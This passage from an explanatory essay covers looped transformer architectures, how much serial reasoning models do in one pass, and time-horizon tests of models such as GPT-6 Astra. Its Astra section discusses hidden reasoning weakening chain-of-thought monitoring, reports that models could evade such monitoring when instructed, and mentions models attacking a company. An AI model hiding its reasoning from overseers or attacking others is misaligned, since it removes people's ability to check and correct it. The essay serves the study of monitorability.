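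In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report figures that show both effects. They trained four models on the same 336 billion tokens. One had 112 distinct layers and 2.9 billion parameters, and the other three each had 28 distinct layers and 730 million parameters. Of these three, one had no loop, one ran all 28 layers four times, and one repeated only its middle 12 layers, running them eight times. Both looped models have an effective depth of 112 (28 × 4 and 8 + 12 × 8 + 8), the same as the large model.

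| Benchmark (% correct) | 28 layers, no loop | All layers looped | Middle layers looped | 112 distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (stored facts) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39.9 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 54.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 12.8 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 |

The middle loop closed 94% of the gap between 28 and 112 layers on GSM8K, but only 25% on TriviaQA. It closed 57% on MATH-500, so distinct weights matter for harder mathematics too. The benchmarks allow answers of more than one token, so these gains don't measure how much the models can do in a single pass.

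The gain depends on where the extra computation goes. The two looped models have the same number of weights and run the same number of layers, but the one that loops only its middle layers scored 12 points higher on MATH-500 and 7 points higher on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues suggest that separate entry and exit layers can specialise in reading the input and producing the output, leaving the shared block to refine intermediate results.

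They also tested Huginn's step of merging the entry layers' output back into the loop. In the middle-loop model, this raised the score on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, from 48.3% to 54.9%, but lowered the MATH-500 score from 32.8% to 29.2%. Regular access to the prompt seems to help when the details are in the prompt, but to interfere somewhat with calculation.

### What one more loop is worth

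A loop takes as much computation as the new layers it replaces, so comparing models with equal numbers of parameters favors the looped one. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that Ouro, which has 2.6 billion parameters and four loops, should be compared with an unlooped model of about 10.4 billion parameters. For Huginn with 32 loops, the comparison model would have 112 billion.

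Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the difference in 116 training runs. Every model had two entry layers, two exit layers and 16 layer runs in between. The 16 runs came from 16 distinct layers, 8 layers run twice, 4 run four times or 2 run eight times. They then fitted a formula that gives each model an effective size of

N_once + r^φ × N_rec,

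where N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop and N_rec the number inside it. If φ were 1, repeating a layer would be as good as adding a new one. If φ were 0, repeating it would achieve nothing.

The best fit was φ = 0.46, so running a block four times is equivalent to giving it 4^0.46, or about 1.9, times as many parameters. In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performed about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

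Training methods change the exponent φ. Sending gradients back through only the last few loops, which many trainers do to save computation, lowered φ to 0.38. Hyperconnections, which carry several parallel streams of values between loops, raised it to 0.65.

These figures measure how well a model predicts web text, which depends heavily on stored knowledge. A repeated layer could be worth half a new one by this measure and still provide a full layer's worth of serial steps for a calculation. The exponent therefore measures how much general ability is lost by looping, but not how much of a question tree a looped model could replace.

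Looping can make training more efficient if developers restore the parameters it removes. SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarises, ran the middle half of the layers twice and made the model narrower to keep computation per token the same. It then added sub-networks to this mixture-of-experts model until its total parameter count matched an ordinary model's. The looped model needed an estimated 6.8 to 18% less training computation to reach the same loss. Schwethelm and colleagues let the number of parameters fall as r rose, which probably explains much of the difference between their results and SMELT's.

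Gao and colleagues also found an advantage, but they matched training time rather than arithmetic. Their model Loopie has 20 billion parameters and 27 layers, each of which runs twice before the next one starts. It does about 42% more arithmetic per token than the comparison model, which has 30 billion parameters and 48 layers. Loopie still took about the same time to train because storing fewer layers freed memory for bigger batches. It overtook the comparison model after about 600 billion of the 800 billion training tokens.

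They stopped at two loops because the benefit of adding more shrank quickly. A developer who cares mainly about training cost therefore has good reason to use few loops, and looping twice can at most double a model's depth.

### Running more loops than in training

If a developer could raise r after training, a looped model could run more serial steps on harder questions. Huginn allows this to some extent. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, mostly levels off after about eight loops, but its accuracy on school mathematics and programming keeps improving with more loops.

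Ouro, by contrast, became less accurate when run well past the four loops used in training. Yang and colleagues found that after eight loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter version's accuracy on GSM8K had fallen 20.47% from its peak. In a much smaller model, a single layer that learned to add four-digit numbers in four loops, they traced this kind of failure to where the network rescales its values. If it rescales only the input to each update, the updates accumulate and the state grows until later loops receive values unlike any in training. If it rescales the state itself, the values stay within bounds but settle into a pattern that gives wrong answers.

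Randomly varying the number of loops during training helped the first kind of network. Yang and colleagues combined this with a penalty on states in which a small disturbance grows from one loop to the next. After they trained Ouro this way, the drop shrank to 8.26%, and peak accuracy on GSM8K rose by 4.01%.

The method aims for a fixed point, a state that another loop leaves unchanged, so that surplus loops don't damage a finished answer. Extra loops wouldn't necessarily let the model finish a longer calculation, because once the state stops changing, further loops add nothing. To follow a deeper tree than it saw in training, a model would have to keep making progress for more loops and reach a fixed point only when the answer was ready.

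### One step per loop, or several

Sesodia and colleagues studied what each repetition does inside looped models. Their models read the links of a ring of 16 points in shuffled order, then a starting point and a number of hops, and had to name the point where the walk ended. For example, a four-hop walk from point 3 might pass through 11, 6 and 2 and end at 9. The training data never labelled the intermediate points, but the researchers knew them and could search for them in the network.

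They compared a block of four layers run eight times with an ordinary 32-layer model. The looped model had 3.2 million parameters and the ordinary one 25.7 million. The table gives the number of training runs, out of five, in which a model learned every walk of 1 to 15 hops:

| Learning rate | Looped model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary model can represent a solution, so its failures at the highest rate come from training. It succeeded in two of five runs at that rate when the researchers added training targets at layers 8, 16 and 24. Sharing weights probably made a step-by-step method easier to find, though the looped models also had a different initialisation and a learned signal that identified the current loop.

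Sesodia and colleagues looked for the intermediate points by training simple classifiers on the network's internal values after each layer. In the looped model, the points became readable one after another, in the order of the walk. In the ordinary model that had learned the task, the classifiers found no point beyond the start of a four-hop walk in the first 25 layers, then found all four between layers 26 and 30.

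A loop doesn't correspond to a fixed step of the algorithm, because the number of hops per loop depended on how many loops the model had. On eight-hop walks, a two-layer block run 16 times made about one hop per loop in two of the three runs examined and finished by loop 12. The four-layer block averaged about one hop per loop, although it sometimes needed two loops for one hop or made two hops in one loop. An eight-layer block run only four times made several hops in each loop.

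On a ring of 16 points, 12 hops forward lead to the same place as 4 hops back, but the two-layer model did not use this shortcut and made all 12 forward hops. The task gives less evidence about doubling, because each link in these decoders can look up only links listed before it, and the shuffled order places many links before the ones that continue them. Doubling worked in the look-up task of Sanford and colleagues because every hop led to earlier text.

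The researchers also checked whether the model used these intermediate points. Partway through the loops, they replaced part of the model's internal state with the same part from a run with a different starting point, then let the remaining loops finish. In two of three training runs, a swap after the second loop or later always made the model complete the walk from the other starting point.

The walks were short, though, and longer ones were hard to learn. On a ring of 32 points, one of three looped models learned walks of up to six hops, another learned one hop, and the third learned none. The ordinary model never got past one hop. Sesodia and colleagues cite even weaker evidence from Huginn. When other researchers decoded its state after each loop, they found little sign of step-by-step reasoning. Ordinary text has no known correct answer for every intermediate step, so it is hard to tell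 whether the steps were absent or the method failed to detect them.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the report named the technique as recurrent depth and relied on one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development.

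Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours in a post that the depth of the computation graph of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't confirm or deny looping, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the post.

Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, presents Astra's looping as fact and writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka, writing about a week after the release, called looping highly likely but unconfirmed. A factor of two would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. In any case, Raschka thought better training methods and data were the main reasons for Astra's success.

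Many of the critics worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. Several told Kahn or wrote publicly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the step "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

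Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the more technical objection that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra's number of loops were adjustable and OpenAI had merely set it low. He asked whether the company could deploy the model with much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and whether the design made depth easier to scale up in future models.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 forum post, argues that a looped model should be no harder to monitor than an ordinary model of the same depth, and perhaps slightly easier, because shared weights limit what the layers can do. But developers can train a looped model cheaply with few loops and add more later, while an ordinary model's depth is fixed. The results from Ouro suggest that adding loops after training can ruin a model that wasn't trained for it, though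 Huginn's results show that suitable training can make it work.

People also disagree about how much hidden depth is too much. The post cites Fabien Roger's proposal that a model counts as reasoning mainly in text if it performs no more than 100,000 serial operations between readable tokens. By Roger's count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model could run 250 such passes in a row and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, reported that experts on circuit complexity thought a depth limit would have to be very low to give much protection.

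Pachocki promised more details of the architecture, but the material OpenAI published in September was mainly about monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade chain-of-thought monitoring when testers instructed them to, but says OpenAI had found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text. In Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI alignment researcher, attributed the decline in monitorability to more capable models and not to "architecture changes". In a later essay cited in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

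If Korbak is right, a model can become harder to monitor with little or no added depth, because it does more with the layers it has. We can't tell how much hidden reasoning Astra does from the ratio of its depth to GPT-4's.

### Looping in place of a question tree

Looping can give a distilled model enough serial steps to match a deep tree, but the model has to carry them out every time it answers, so looping achieves only part of the goal of distillation. In the earlier example, where each level of the tree needs ten separate layers, a 60-layer model runs out of layers after six rounds of distillation. Running all its layers twice raises the limit to 12 rounds, and running them four times raises it to 24, with four times the computation per token.

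Looping can also deepen the tree, because the copies in the tree are earlier versions of the same model. If they loop too, each call contains more serial steps. When the tree and the distilled model use the same r, a path of seven single-pass calls is seven times as deep as one pass, whatever r is. To match the tree's depth, the distilled model needs a larger r each round.

When the copies write long answers, the tree has far more available depth than any current looped model. In the earlier example, seven copies in a row each wrote 1,000 tokens, so matching that path's available depth would take 7,000 runs through all the layers. Huginn's 64 loops of four layers make 256 layer runs, about three passes through an 80-layer model. The tree's answers may not need all that depth, but if they do, looping would save little waiting time.

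Looping could save much more on trees that are wide and shallow. In the earlier table, the tree with ten parallel sub-questions per copy had 1,111,111 calls but only seven on its longest path. If each loop could do the work of one level, seven loops would be enough. But the model would have to handle up to a million sub-questions at once within its width, which is realistic only if most of them overlap or don't affect the answer.

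Safety is harder to preserve in a loop than in a tree. An overseer of a tree can read every sub-question and answer and reject a bad one before it affects the result, whereas in a loop the corresponding information is a list of numbers that the overseer can't read. Developers can at least calculate in advance how deep the unreadable part is, as Sheffield and colleagues point out, but the calculation depends on deployment settings, including the number of loops.

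Iterated amplification might make the loops easier to interpret. Sesodia and colleagues could follow their models because every intermediate step had a known answer. Their training data also covered walks of every length, and they don't claim that the same pattern would form without these two conditions. A question tree meets similar conditions, since the trainers have the sub-answers and also train the model on the sub-questions. They could add a training target for the model to produce the first level's answers after one loop, the second level's after two, and so on. But the model would lose any shortcut that skips a level, and it could still do other work in the parts of its state that the target doesn't cover.

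## How much serial reasoning current models do in one pass

Researchers can test how much reasoning a trained model of any architecture does in one pass by making it answer immediately. They ask questions with very short answers, forbid written reasoning, and check that the model produced none.

To put different tasks on one scale, they use the time a person would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it gets right half the time. Researchers find it by fitting a curve to the model's results, in which the success rate on tasks of length t is

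1/(1 + (t/h)ˢ).

Here h is the horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the success rate is 1/2.

### Competition mathematics

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 and other models on mathematics. He told each model to reply with only a number and included ten sample problems with answers but no working. For the Claude models, he also started the reply with "Answer:" so the model had to continue with the number.

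He couldn't use the best-known competition problems because Opus 4.5 had probably memorised answers to them. It got 80 to 90% right without reasoning, and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. He instead collected 907 easier problems, mostly from American middle-school contests and little-known Hungarian ones. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of these without reasoning and 91% when it could reason first.

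Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how many minutes each problem would take a typical person who qualifies for the AIME math competition, but nobody timed people on these problems. When the prompt repeated each problem five times, the model solved about half of those it had rated at three to four minutes, so its horizon was about three and a half minutes. If all its estimates were twice the real times, the true horizon would be half as long. The model might also underestimate the time for problems that are easy for models, which would make its success rate fall more smoothly with estimated time than with real time.

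### GPT-6 Astra

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both figures, along with the institute's warning that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) covers a wider range of tasks. In September 2026, it tested Astra on 31 benchmarks that need only a single-token answer and six that need longer ones. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37, which left too few failures for a reliable curve. Fitting the 31 single-token benchmarks gave a horizon of 150 minutes with s = 0.276. That curve implies that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could do 27% of tasks that take a person 96 hours.

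The team found such long horizons implausible, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail every question. This lowered the estimated horizon to 19 minutes, with a 95% interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Their rough guess is 15 to 40 minutes. They had forecast, using data up to April 2026, that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

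A reader of the post doubted that Astra would score zero on two-hour tasks, and would say only that its horizon, if it has one, is probably above 8 minutes. The new curve supports this doubt, because it gives a 26% success rate at two hours. The team replied that adding even one benchmark of 32-hour tasks, all of them failed, would lower their median estimate from 7.2 hours to 1.6 hours. This is a reasonable argument for adding some long tasks, but the ten invented scores of zero shorten the fitted horizon by a factor of eight, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

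Results on separate reasoning tasks don't depend on this assumption:

| Task | GPT-5.5 (% correct) | GPT-6 Astra (% correct) | Astra's horizon on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ups of up to ten hops | 63 | 100 | Too long to measure |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind grid patterns) | 28 | 92 | Too long to measure |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1 | 55 | 6 minutes |
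| Sudoku | 25 | 31 | 1.5 minutes |
| Hash computation | 4 | 20 | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3 | 15 | 15 seconds |

The comparison slightly favours Astra, because the team gave it a new prompt that was better at making models answer immediately. But the increase from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2 is probably too large for the prompt alone to explain, while Sudoku scores hardly improved.

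Astra's perfect score on look-ups is only weak evidence of how deep its serial reasoning can go. At one look-up per layer, ten hops need about 11 layers, and frontier models have around 100. Measuring Astra's limit would require much longer chains.

### What filler tokens add

Greenblatt also tested whether extra text in the prompt helps models that can't reason before answering. Putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots, meaningless Latin text, and repeating the problem five times worked about as well. On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, including the numbers from 1 to 100 raised accuracy from 47% to 59%.

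Astra gained more on competition mathematics:

| Filler: counting from 1 to | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.5 |
| 500 | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 11.6 |

Filler tokens add width but no depth. So on the problems that Astra or Opus 4.5 solved only with filler, the model already had enough layers but too few positions for parallel work.

In an expression such as (12 × 7) − (35 × 4), neither product depends on the other. A model could compute each product at a different filler token, then subtract. Greenblatt measured only the models' answers, so we don't know whether they do this. Both of his datasets involve a lot of arithmetic, and he says the gains might come entirely from the arithmetic.

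Repeating the problem may also help because every word in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy. A token can use only itself and earlier tokens, so with a single copy, the first words can't draw on the question at the end. But filler at the end of the prompt doesn't have this advantage and helped Opus 4.5 just as much, so extra width alone can produce gains of this size.

Models don't automatically benefit from filler. GPT-4.1 showed no clear gain, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 53% to 32% with filler, although repeating the problem ten times raised it to 68%. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable gain from repeats or filler. Very long filler often lowered accuracy, and Opus 4.5 scored three points lower on arithmetic after counting to 1,000 than after counting to 100. So when filler stops helping, we can't conclude that depth is the limit.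 The model may not have learned to use the extra positions, because ordinary training text contains little filler.

The gains are also modest in human terms. Greenblatt estimates that repeating the problem lengthens a capable model's horizon by a factor of about 1.3.

### Recalling one fact to find another

The question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" is a small question tree written as one question. An overseer would first ask how old Tesla was when he died, get 86, and then ask which element has atomic number 86. The second call can't start until the first has finished. A model that immediately answers "radon" has to do both steps in one pass, unless it has a shortcut that lets it skip one.

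Such shortcuts are common. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it answers correctly without working out the year. They therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

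*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter control, in which researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts in one pass, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. Whether a model can combine two facts it knows therefore depends on how it learned them.

Greenblatt returned to natural facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. He combined facts that were unlikely to appear together and made sure that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and GPT-4 got about 10% and 4%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he counted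 any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that this check missed some hidden reasoning.

He then compared how well models recall facts in parallel and in sequence. Opus 4.5 got 86% of questions right when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, but only 7% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% to 36%. The extra dependent step caused most of the errors, even though the models surely know the elements by number.

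One such question is which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 76 + 6 = 82, so the answer is lead. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts.

Filler adds no serial steps, so it is odd that filler helps so much with a serial task. The extra positions might let the model retrieve several possible facts at once and keep those that fit. Whatever the mechanism, Gemini had enough layers to answer the questions it got right only with filler.

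### Layers that hold the wrong facts

Opus 4.5 did far better when the facts were in the prompt. Greenblatt gave it a table for each step, such as a list of Nobel laureates by year, and repeated the problem and tables. It then answered every two- and three-step question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. The number of steps was the same, so the difficulty is largely in recalling facts from the weights.

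In an ordinary transformer, each layer runs once at each position per pass. Suppose a model works out Tesla's age in layer 40, and only layer 20 stores the link from 86 to radon. The model can't return to layer 20 to use that link in the same pass, even with 60 layers left. To answer, it needs a second copy of the link after layer 40. This might also explain why models have trouble with invented facts, if brief training stores each one in fewer layers than long training on web text would.

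A model could therefore fail at two-step recall even when it has many more layers than the task needs. This is especially likely if its later layers mostly refine an answer instead of looking up new facts, as layer-skipping experiments by Csordás, Manning and Potts suggest.

Training can increase the number of steps a model does in one pass. With enough training, the twelve-layer GPT-2 of Yao and colleagues answered every four-step question about invented people correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro, a vastly larger model, was close to chance on Greenblatt's four-step questions. The two tests aren't equally hard, because Greenblatt's questions draw on a much wider range of facts, but twelve layers are evidently enough for four steps of recall. Forced-answer tests measure what a model has learned to do in one pass, and a model distilled for the purpose might do much more.

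### Longer chains in Astra

Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, suspected at first that Astra's mathematics scores came from leaked problems. It was hard to see how else a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 could immediately solve problems that take half an hour. So Subramani wrote 24 new prompts and ran each at least 20 times on both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom Belgrade named its airport. Other versions replace "Belgrade" with a longer description, and each line below adds one step:

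| How the question describes Belgrade | Astra (% correct) | Sol (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100 | 30 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. Repeating a prompt 20 or 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, but is weak evidence about other questions with the same number of steps. In another example, Subramani added two steps by describing sake as the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white, and Astra still answered correctly every time. Steps that use familiar facts seem to be much easier for Astra than steps that use rare ones.

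Because the questions were new, Subramani no longer strongly suspects leaked problems, and thinks looping may be the cause. A looped model runs its early layers again, so it can retrieve a fact stored there after working out which fact it needs. That would remove the obstacle described above without making the model much deeper. But OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra loops its layers, and nobody has compared two versions of the model that differ only in looping.

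### Why human minutes don't count steps

Astra's horizon is 24 minutes on competition mathematics and 15 seconds on KenKen, about a hundred times shorter. If human minutes measured how many steps a model can do in sequence, the two figures would be much closer. Subramani also points out that a person who knew the facts could answer the airport questions in under two minutes, yet Astra often fails the longer ones.

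Two of Greenblatt's problems, both rated at three to four minutes, show why a problem's time rating may not reflect how much serial reasoning a model does to solve it. The first, which Opus 4.5 answered correctly, asks in how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. A person might reason that the first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the one after that has three, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. A model that has often seen this kind of problem may instead recall that eight objects can be paired in 105 ways.

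The second question is how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. A person can try the nine possible first digits in turn and find that eight of them work. A network could check all nine at once and then count, which takes more width but hardly any more depth. Opus 4.5 got the question wrong, even though answering it doesn't take a long chain of steps.

People also spend part of their time reading, writing and checking, which a model may do faster or not at all. At five seconds per step, a person would complete 360 steps in half an hour, but Astra's half-hour horizon is not evidence that it can do 360 dependent steps in one pass. Its results on chains of five or six facts suggest that it usually can't.

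A more direct measure would count how many steps a model can do in one pass on tasks that it can't answer from memory and that have no known constant-depth shortcut. One such task is tracking a random list of rearrangements, which He and colleagues used. Small models trained on this task could track far longer lists in one pass than Qwen3-32B, which had no such training. Training a distilled model on the task and testing it on increasingly long lists would distinguish too few layers from too little practice much better than a horizon in minutes does.
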